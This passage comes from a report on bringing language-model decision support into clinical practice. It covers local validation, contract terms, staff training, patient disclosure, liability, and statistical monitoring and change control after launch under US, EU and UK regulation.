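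Language models can also perform worse in a new setting. Truhn and Kather (2026) warn in *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* that a hospital's style of notes and its laboratory panels can change a model's recommendations without anyone noticing. They recommend a shadow deployment at the hospital itself, where the model's recommendations are judged against its specialists' decisions. The GP group could instead run the model on past notes and have its doctors judge the answers afresh.

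Suppose the supplier claims that 5% of answers are wrong, and the group's doctors find 9 wrong answers in 100 randomly chosen notes (invented figures). The true rate could be from about 5% to 16%, so the supplier's claim might still be correct. If they find 27 wrong answers in 300 notes, the range narrows to about 6% to 13%, and the tool is probably worse here than the supplier claimed. At ten minutes a note, the larger test takes 50 hours. A small practice can't easily spare that, so it makes sense for practices with similar patients and record systems to share the work.

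Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them on local data. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61% of US hospitals using such models had tested their accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Their survey dates from 2023 and mostly covered older models.

The group should decide before the test what result would stop the purchase. It should also review each wrong answer. If most come from one practice that types allergies into the free text, changing how that practice keeps records may help more than choosing another tool.

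### Contract terms

Because the US disclosure rule is ending, American buyers will depend more on their contracts. The table lists terms that the GP group could ask for, and the time limits in it are invented.

| Subject | Possible term | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of any change to the model, prompt, retrieval or filters, so that the group can repeat its test | The foundation model's owner may give the supplier less notice |
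| Logs | Access to the input, output, sources and model version for every answer | Logs contain patient data, so the group has to protect them |
| Incidents | Each side reports a suspected harmful answer within one working day, and the supplier warns its other customers | The supplier may fear that a report will count as an admission of fault |
| Patient data | A list of every company that receives the data, and no training on them without permission | The tool may send data to outside services by design |
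| Compensation | The supplier pays for harm caused by defects in the tool and carries insurance | Standard contracts may put this cost on the buyer |

Truhn and Kather compare controlling model updates to managing a hospital's list of approved drugs. They say that version changes "cannot be silent" and should require repeat testing and a recorded approval. They also want everything the system adds to a patient's record to carry a label with the question asked, the sources, the model version and an estimate of confidence. Without this label, a doctor who finds a wrong entry a year later can't tell where it came from.

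A small practice has little power to negotiate, but it can join a larger buyer or wait until the supplier's standard terms improve. The compensation clause needs particular attention because health software suppliers have a history of making customers accept the risk. In JAMA in 2009, Koppel and Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses, some of which protected the supplier even when it knew about the fault.

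European organisations will have duties that they can't pass to the supplier by contract. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists the main duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. Organisations must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people and support them, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a risk. These duties have been postponed on the same timetable as Article 13.

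### Training and unapproved chatbots

The Association of Coloproctology of Great Britain and Ireland, which represents colorectal surgeons, surveyed its members in early 2025. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (Kinross, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found that about a third of the 122 respondents could explain large language models, and that 88.5% wanted formal training in using AI safely.

Qazi and colleagues' trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that general training won't be enough. The GP group could instead train its GPs on wrong answers from its own local test. A GP who has seen this tool miss "hives after amoxicillin" knows what kind of error to look for. Penda's experience in Nairobi suggests that coaching during the first weeks of use matters at least as much as a course beforehand.

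Staff may already be using other generative AI tools. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 UK GPs by Blease and colleagues, one in five used generative AI in their practice, and 28% of those users had asked it for possible diagnoses. Introducing an approved tool won't by itself stop staff from using others, especially if it is slower than the chatbot on a doctor's phone.

Clinical experts disagree about which uses to allow. Kinross and colleagues consider publicly available chatbots "currently unsafe for use in direct clinical care", partly because they are not regulated medical devices. Devanand and colleagues accept that individual intensive care doctors may use models informally for low-risk tasks, such as writing teaching materials and drafting discharge summaries, if a clinician reviews the result. They want institutional guidance before anyone uses a model to summarise cases for ward rounds.

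Both groups prohibit putting identifiable patient data into public chatbots. Discharge summaries are therefore a poor example of permitted use, because a patient may be identifiable even with the name removed. A colleague could easily recognise a 34-year-old admitted to the local hospital on a given date with a rare disease.

Truhn and Kather expect institutions to offer private, approved alternatives. This seems more realistic than a ban, which a practice can't enforce on personal phones. The group could forbid patient data and questions about an individual's diagnosis or dose in unapproved tools, allow general questions if the doctor checks the answers against a reliable source, and provide an approved tool for the rest. It should also let staff report mistakes made with a chatbot without automatic punishment, or it will probably never hear about most of them.

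### What clinical bodies ask for

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance is voluntary, but it was the first of its kind from a body whose inspections hospitals take seriously. The table compares it with what other bodies ask for.

| Body | Main requests | Force |
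|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Local governance, checks for risk and bias, monitoring, training, confidential incident reports, and notice to patients | Voluntary |
| WHO | Independent audits after release of models used on a large scale, and compensation for people they harm | Advice, mainly to governments |
| NHS England and the MHRA, on AI scribes | Clinical oversight, local governance, training and sound procurement | Guidance, alongside binding safety standards |
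| AMA | Disclosure when AI directly affects care, and limits on doctors' liability | Association policy |
| General Medical Council (GMC) | Doctors answer for the decisions they make with AI | Professional standards, which can affect a doctor's licence |
| Colorectal surgeons' taskforce | Validation, training, consent, and a record of AI's role in each decision | Advice to members |

The bodies broadly agree that somebody in the organisation should be in charge of AI, that staff need training and that a clinician should remain responsible for care. These are the easiest requests to meet on paper. None of them sets an error rate above which a hospital should refuse to use a tool.

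Guidance also goes out of date quickly. The surgeons' report, from September 2025, lists scribes that summarise consultations as an example of medical devices. Ten months later, the MHRA took the view that scribes that only summarise are not medical devices. A hospital that followed the older advice could have rejected a scribe for lacking a certificate it didn't need. The MHRA also asks NHS boards to review any change in a scribe's functions that could alter its legal status, which is sensible because a supplier can add a "suggest diagnosis" button in an ordinary update.

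The sharpest disagreement is about responsibility. The GMC regulates doctors, not software companies, so its standards concentrate on the doctor's decision. Under AMA policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. Anyone who requires doctors to use a tool, and so prevents them from reducing its risks, should also be liable under that policy for the resulting harm. Both positions could hold in the same case, but a doctor who follows a hospital's instructions needs to know which one a court would apply.

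### Telling patients

California's law on AI messages to patients, AB 3030, took effect on 1 January 2025. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to patients about their health, the message must say so and explain how to reach a person. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. It wouldn't apply to the hypothetical tool, because the tool's suggestions go only to the GP.

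Texas has gone further, with a law that took effect on 1 September 2025 requiring practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell the patient. A second law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires disclosure when AI is used in a health service or treatment, but allows more time in an emergency. Texas patients would therefore have to be told about the tool. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order doesn't repeal them. Organisations still need to check whether a court or Congress has changed the law in their state.

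The AI Act would not require European GPs to tell patients about the tool. Its duty to inform people when AI is used in decisions about them applies only to a separate list of high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits. Its duty to inform people who interact directly with an AI system does not cover patients here, because only the GP interacts with the tool.

The UK has no specific law requiring such a notice either, though data protection law requires practices to explain how they use patients' data. Respondents to the UK National Commission's call for evidence wanted more openness with patients, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. Kinross and colleagues would require consent when generative AI affects a patient's ability to make their own decisions, for example by changing the risks of treatment. They also want patients to know whether a tool is still experimental.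 Their round table consisted of surgeons, a nurse, computer scientists and lawyers, with no patients listed.

The GP could usefully tell the patient that software suggested a diagnosis, that the GP has checked it, and that the patient can ask for a consultation without the software. A poster that says "we use AI" would be less useful because it gives the patient little to act on. The practice can provide a consultation without the software only if its doctors can still work without it.

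### Discrimination

A US rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act makes healthcare organisations that receive federal money responsible for discrimination through decision-support tools. Since 1 May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. ONC's October rule doesn't change this, and National Law Review advises developers to keep checking their duties under nondiscrimination laws. The health department can amend the section 1557 rule separately, so organisations should confirm its current text.

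The rule suits a risk calculator with a box for race. A language model reads the whole note, which usually gives the patient's age and sex and often mentions ethnicity or disability, so a hospital should assume that the tool uses all of these details. The hospital can't simply delete them, because age and sex matter to many diagnoses. For example, the 72-year-old woman's age is a reason to consider giant cell arteritis.

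The hospital therefore has to check in its local test whether results differ between groups of patients. Its duty remains even though ONC is removing the source attributes, which would have helped by describing how the developer had tested for fairness.

### Who answers for harm

Suppose the tool suggests amoxicillin for a patient whose allergy to it is recorded only in free text, the GP prescribes it, and the patient dies. A court deciding a negligence claim would ask whether each party had taken reasonable care. The GP could have read the record or asked the patient. The practice might have switched off the allergy check because of false alarms, and the supplier might never have tested the tool on notes like this one. More than one of them could have to pay damages.

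It is unsettled how a UK court would divide the blame. Browne Jacobson reports that 761 people and organisations answered the National Commission's call for evidence, and that 77% to 88% of respondents, depending on the group, thought the legal framework was insufficient or full of significant gaps. People with complaints are more likely to respond to such a call, but lawyers have similar doubts. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group chaired by a senior judge, has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient can't sue the software. Browne Jacobson expected the taskforce to publish a fuller statement on liability soon. State-backed schemes pay most negligence claims against NHS doctors in England, so a doctor is more likely to face a GMC investigation than to pay damages personally.

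American courts have said little about language models. Mello and Guha reviewed more than 800 US cases involving software for a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found few that involved injuries from AI. Cases about older software give some guidance. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a family alleged that the design of a hospital's ordering software had delayed a patient's monitoring after surgery, and a federal appeals court allowed their claim against the software's maker to continue. The maker of a decision-support tool therefore can't assume that a doctor's involvement protects it.

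The clearest new rule is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the foundation model's developer. A doctor's own negligence remains a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

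Many clinicians think they will carry too much of the blame. In the colorectal survey, 76.2% were concerned about liability if AI contributed to a bad outcome. Lawton and colleagues argued in 2024 that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" who absorb the legal consequences of systems they didn't design and can't inspect. Suppliers benefit from describing their tools as support for the doctor's decision. In the United States, this description can help keep a tool outside device law, and after an injury the supplier can cite it to argue that the doctor was responsible.

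Doctors already rely on things they can't inspect, such as blood tests and drugs, and are legally required only to use them reasonably. But a laboratory is responsible for its own mistakes, and its error rates are usually well known. A GP using the hypothetical tool may know only its average error rate across all patients. A legal duty to spot 16 wrong answers among 800 a week could also be too demanding for a GP.

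Doctors may also face legal risk if they reject the tool's advice. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, US adults judged a hypothetical radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56% when no AI was involved and 73% when AI had detected the bleed but the radiologist had disagreed. Real juries hear more evidence, but doctors who expect this reaction may accept suggestions they would otherwise have rejected.

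Removing doctors' liability altogether would be a mistake, because it would weaken their reason to check the model's answers. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could control. The supplier would answer for an untested model change, the practice for switching off the allergy check, and the GP for ignoring a clear warning. A contract can divide the cost between the supplier and the practice in this way, but it can't stop a patient from suing the GP. If the logs don't record which version of the model gave the answer and what the screen showed, the GP may be unable to prove that somebody else was at fault.

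## Monitoring the tool and controlling changes after launch

The hypothetical GP tool passed its tests, and the group of practices bought it. It now answers 800 of the 1,000 cases each week and gets 16 of those answers (2%) wrong. These figures describe one version of the tool used on one set of patients, and both the tool and the patients will change.

### What changes

A change in performance after launch is called drift, and it is sometimes caused by changes in the patients. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off Epic's sepsis alert in April 2020 because changes in its patients during the Covid-19 pandemic were causing spurious alerts.

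Medical advice changes. If a new guideline lowers the blood pressure at which GPs should start treatment, an answer that was right under the old guideline can become wrong. The supplier may also change the tool, and a prompt edit meant to shorten answers could remove warnings too.

The owner of the foundation model can change it without telling anyone. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Critics replied that the model's behaviour had changed without any loss of ability, but that distinction would not help a GP who relied on the old behaviour.

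The usual theory of drift doesn't fit language models well. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, explain that an older clinical model learned one task from one population, so its performance was bound to decline as that population changed. A general language model wasn't trained on a particular clinic's patients. Its performance may vary with the prompt, the setting or the age of its knowledge, but there is no steady decline to plan for, so the practices have to keep checking its performance.

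### How each signal can mislead

The most direct check is for doctors to review a random sample of answers, say 100 a week. If the reviewers become stricter, the tool will seem to have got worse. The practices can test for this by mixing in some answers from last spring and comparing the new marks with the original ones. Reviewers also see only what the GP wrote, so they can't know about a symptom that nobody asked about.

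Rerunning a fixed set of test cases every night is inexpensive and can quickly reveal a change in the model, but not a change in the patients. When a new guideline comes out, a tool that follows it correctly will lose marks until somebody updates the answer key. The score can also stay the same while ten new mistakes replace ten old ones, so the software should compare the answers from each run as well as the scores.

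The override rate, which is the share of answers that GPs reject, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose GPs reject half of the 16 wrong answers and 1% of the right ones, for a total of about 16 overrides a week, and the total then falls to 12. The table gives two invented explanations for the fall.

| Explanation | Wrong answers | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
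|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool has improved | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| GPs check less carefully | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The logs look identical in both cases, but three times as many errors reach patients in the second. Reviewing accepted answers is the only way to tell the cases apart.

Deferral rates are ambiguous too. They may fall because a new model is more confident, whether or not it is more accurate, or because fewer patients have complicated problems that month. A sudden jump is still a useful hint that somebody has changed the model.

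Incident reports can reveal severe errors that a sample would miss, but the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of errors. Browne Jacobson reports that many British clinicians don't know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which they report suspected problems with medicines and devices, covers AI devices. A training session could therefore double the number of reports even if the tool hasn't changed. The tool's omissions are especially easy to miss. If the man with anaemia is diagnosed with bowel cancer a year later, his doctors may not connect the diagnosis with a test that the tool failed to suggest.

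Differences in error rates between groups of patients can go unnoticed when few answers from each group are reviewed. If 5 of the 100 answers reviewed each week concern patients who need an interpreter, it would take almost two years to notice that the tool's error rate for them had doubled from 2% to 4%. Reviewing every answer about these patients, about 40 a week, would cut this to 12 weeks. But a practice that compares 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

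### How long it takes to notice a change

Suppose the tool's error rate rises from 2% to 3%, so that GPs get 24 wrong answers a week instead of 16. If the old rate is known, the number of answers that doctors have to review is about:

*n* = (1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the old error rate and *p*₁ is the new one. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's power). With *p*₀ = 0.02 and *p*₁ = 0.03, the top of the fraction is about 0.175 and the bottom is 0.0001, so *n* is about 1,750.

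| Change in the error rate | Answers to review | Time at 100 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 480 | 5 weeks |
| 2% to 3% | 1,750 | 17 weeks |
| 2% to 2.5% | 6,600 | 15 months |
| 0.1% to 0.2% (severe errors only) | 9,900 | 23 months |

In those 17 weeks, GPs would receive about 140 more wrong answers than before, and the review would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the change. If the reviewers recognised only half of the errors, the review would take about 35 weeks.

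The calculation also assumes that the practices know the old rate exactly. If the 2% comes from 20 errors in 1,000 test answers, the true rate could already have been 3%. Without knowing the old rate, the practices would need to review about 3,800 answers from each of the two periods to compare them.

Doctors can check results before reaching a fixed total, but testing for significance every week would cause many false alarms. A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, accounts for repeated checks. Each wrong answer adds 0.405, or ln(0.03/0.02), to a running score, and each right answer subtracts 0.010. The score can't fall below zero, and a score of 3 triggers an alarm. At 100 answers a week, the chart would take about ten weeks on average to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, with a false alarm roughly every two years.

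No method based on sampling answers can protect a single group of practices from rare, severe errors. If the severe error rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, about 80 extra severe errors would reach GPs before the samples were likely to reveal the change. Twenty similar groups that each reviewed 100 answers a week and pooled the results would need only five weeks to detect the change. This is a good reason for the supplier or a regulator to collect the figures centrally, if all the groups use the same version of the tool.

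### When to suspend the tool

The practices should agree on a suspension rule before launch, because agreeing on one will be harder once GPs depend on the tool. The rule needs several triggers, and the ones used here are invented.

| Trigger | Response | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more wrong answers in a week's sample of 100 | Suspend the tool that day | About one every five years |
| A score of 3 on the cumulative sum chart | Look for the cause, and go back to the previous version if possible | About one every two years |
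| A second prescription within a year for a drug to which the patient has an allergy recorded in free text | Stop the tool from naming drugs | 9% chance in a year |

The first trigger is for sudden failures, and the second is for slow decline. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, the first week's sample would have an 88% chance of setting off the first trigger.

The third doesn't depend on sampling. The safety case estimated one such prescription every two years with the allergy check working and five a year without it. If the check stopped working, the second report would come after about five months on average, assuming somebody recognised and reported both prescriptions. For a hazard this serious, the practices should also investigate the first one immediately.

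Suspending the tool means GPs lose its right answers as well as its wrong ones. Kellogg and colleagues also warn that clinicians may lose skills while they use these models, which makes the models hard to switch off. It may be enough to stop the tool from naming drugs and let it continue to suggest diagnoses.

### Monitoring capabilities instead of tasks

A hospital may use one foundation model for dozens of tasks, and reviewing 100 answers a week for each task would be impractical. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which tracks the abilities that the tasks share, such as summarising, extracting information or translating.

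In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. Staff occasionally notice missing information in each type of document, but too rarely to see a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the omissions happen when the input exceeds a certain length, and it fixes the problem in all three tasks by shortening the input.

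If the hospital reviews 100 answers a week from each of the three tasks, pooling the results would let it reach 1,750 in about six weeks instead of 17.5. But pooling helps only if the same fault affects all three tasks. If only the discharge instructions get worse, the unchanged results from the other two tasks will make the decline harder to detect.

Under the proposal, automated measures and other language models screen outputs often, and people review the flagged cases, which limits the work. Those models need checking too, and a person who reads only flagged cases will never see what the screening missed. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities or agreed thresholds for raising an alarm, and that very high-risk uses, which include the invented tool, will probably still need their own monitoring. The proposal is well argued but has not been tested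 in a trial. For small practices, the most useful part may be the suggestion that institutions using the same model share what they find.

### Planned changes and another company's model

Device law traditionally assumes that a product stays the same. If a supplier makes a change that could significantly affect safety, it may need a new authorisation. A predetermined change control plan avoids this by letting the regulator authorise certain future changes in advance. US law has allowed these plans since the end of 2022, and the FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that each has three parts:

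1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, with acceptance criteria.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

For the invented tool, the plan might cover updates to the guideline database. After each update, the supplier would rerun its tests, including the 780 notes with allergies in free text, and cancel the update if the tool failed them. This works well because the supplier knows what it is changing and can reverse it.

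A new version of another company's foundation model is much harder to plan for. The supplier can't describe the change in advance, because the model's owner may not have decided on it yet. The change can affect every answer, so testing one feature isn't enough. The owner may also retire the old version before the supplier has finished testing the new one, so the supplier can't go back to it. Kellogg and colleagues add that it may not always be known when a vendor has updated a model.

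The supplier could write a plan allowing any new version that passes a fixed set of tests. The regulator would then be approving the tests rather than each change, so the tests would have to be very good. Checking for a rise from 2% to 3% requires judging about 1,750 answers, which takes about 290 hours at ten minutes each, and the supplier would have to repeat this for every new version.

It is better for the supplier to use a fixed version of the model, under a contract that keeps that version available long enough to test the next one. A supplier that runs an openly available model on its own computers already controls which version it uses, though it also has to maintain the model. A supplier with neither arrangement can't honestly promise to control changes to its product.

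Master files might help with the lack of information. The FDA already accepts them for device components and materials. A company files confidential information with the agency and gives device makers permission to refer to it, so they can rely on the information without seeing it. In its August discussion paper, the FDA asks whether this could work for foundation models. Such a file might describe the model's training, known weaknesses and update policy.

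A master file would save each supplier from trying to obtain the same information, but filing would be voluntary. The owner of a general-purpose model may see little reason to file if medical products are a small part of its business. The owner would also need to revise the file after each update to keep it current. Even a complete master file wouldn't show how the finished tool performs with its own prompt, sources and filters.

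### Duties already in force

Suppliers of medical devices already have legal duties after launch. Since June 2025, regulations in Great Britain have required them to have a monitoring plan and report serious incidents to the MHRA, usually within 15 days. EU device law has similar requirements. In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals there must also report, but doctors' offices are exempt.

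None of these laws requires a weekly sample or sets an error rate at which the supplier must suspend a tool. The American duties don't apply to software outside device law, so if the invented tool gave a ranked list of options and met all four criteria for the exemption, its supplier wouldn't have to report a death to the FDA under these rules.

### The American trade-off

According to Lenz, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. In its discussion paper, the agency suggests repeated benchmarking, having clinicians review samples, and monitoring for declining performance. Lenz points out that current quality rules require new verification when a device's design changes, but a generative product can drift without any distinct change. She thinks the rules may need updating.

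Earlier FDA guidance also allowed data collected after launch to settle remaining questions about some devices' effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

Relying on data collected after launch makes sense for errors that are common, mild and easy to recognise, since a few weeks of use can reveal more about them than a small study before launch. It is a poor way to learn about rare, severe errors, because many patients could be harmed before the data revealed the problem. For example, the FDA could accept more uncertainty at launch about how often the tool recommends an unnecessary blood test, but not about how often it misses an allergy.

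A US pilot already lets some products reach patients without standard marketing authorisation. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) names four participants (Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind) and says they must send regulators data on how their technology performs. The source is a health AI company's blog, so it is weak evidence on the details. The pilot is probably TEMPO, which also includes Limbic. The FDA announced TEMPO in December 2025 for digital devices that help manage chronic conditions, and it isn't limited to generative AI.

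Supporters argue that there are too few clinicians, and that a product would be obsolete by the end of a multi-year trial. Critics object that the companies largely define their own safety boundaries, and that patients will be harmed if monitoring doesn't catch errors quickly.

The supporters are right that delay has drawbacks, but Penda's study in Nairobi shows that a comparison with ordinary care doesn't have to take years. Without such a comparison, the companies could report thousands of satisfied patients and still not know whether their products had helped.

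### The UK National Commission

The MHRA set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on how Britain should regulate AI in healthcare. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its 44 recommendations, which are not binding, on 10 September. It had gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

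The National Commission into the Regulation of AI mainly argues that current regulation suits products that stay the same, while AI products may change quickly and perform differently in different places. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence thought the current framework insufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more monitoring after launch.

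Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* divides the recommendations into three groups: regulation throughout a product's life (1 to 23), shared responsibility (24 to 34), and trust and transparency (35 to 44). Several would affect decision support:

- **Staged authorisation.** A new model would first reach patients under close supervision, which the MHRA compares to a learner driver's L-plates. HTN adds that the healthcare providers involved would have to show that they were ready for AI.
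- **Continuous monitoring.** Suppliers would report on performance more regularly, and have a set process for reporting a decline.
- **Planned changes.** Recommendation 6 would introduce predetermined change control plans, including for devices that adapt during use.
- **Public information.** Patients could search for safety information about a particular device, including incidents.
- **Penalties.** The MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers, which could include fines for manufacturers that break the law.

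*Safe, Fast and Trusted*, from the technology trade association techUK, describes plans for "escalation where performance degrades". Escalation could presumably end with a product's removal, but removal is not automatic. The MHRA can already suspend the supply of an unsafe device under a 2021 act.

The comparison with learner drivers is useful but imperfect. Suppose doctors reviewed 100 of the invented tool's answers a week during a three-month learner period. Even if they found no severe errors in the 1,300 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.23%, or almost two severe errors a week. The tool's foundation model may also be replaced after that period, whereas a driver is still the same person after passing the test. Full authorisation should therefore depend on an agreed way of handling new models.

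Continuous monitoring also needs staff. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said that the "real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems. This seems right, because recommending monitoring doesn't give practices the time to do it. If each review takes ten minutes, one group of practices would need about 17 hours a week to review 100 answers.

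On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this made no immediate change to the law. Some of the commitments are cautious. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) says the government agreed that the MHRA should "explore" additional enforcement powers, and that the agency will also explore staged authorisation.

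| Next step | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance on predetermined change control plans | By December 2026 | Draft guidance |
| Consultation on which software is a device and how to classify it | By spring 2027 | New regulations would follow |
| Full implementation plan | By spring 2027 | Government plan |
| Master files for foundation models | No date | The MHRA will explore a voluntary scheme |
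| New licensing system for devices | No date | Needs the health bill to pass, then further regulations |

The licensing system could let the MHRA assess devices itself instead of relying on independent bodies, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The consultation could also affect general-purpose chatbots, because the MHRA plans to consider a product's functions, design and context when deciding what the product is for. At present, a company can often stay outside device law by limiting what it claims about its product.

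*Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026), which draws on Reuters, describes the UK as the first country to develop comprehensive rules for AI-based medical devices. This overstates the UK's lead, because the British rules are still mostly plans and the EU's AI Act is already law, although most of its requirements for medical devices won't apply for years.

The MHRA will test some of the ideas in the third phase of AI Airlock, its programme for working out with companies how to regulate AI devices. The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and included seven case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, which is not formal guidance. Applications for the third phase opened on 6 October. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says the third phase will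 focus on monitoring devices after launch and managing them safely throughout their lives. A useful project would be for several practices to pool their reviews of one tool and see how quickly they notice a deliberate change by the supplier.
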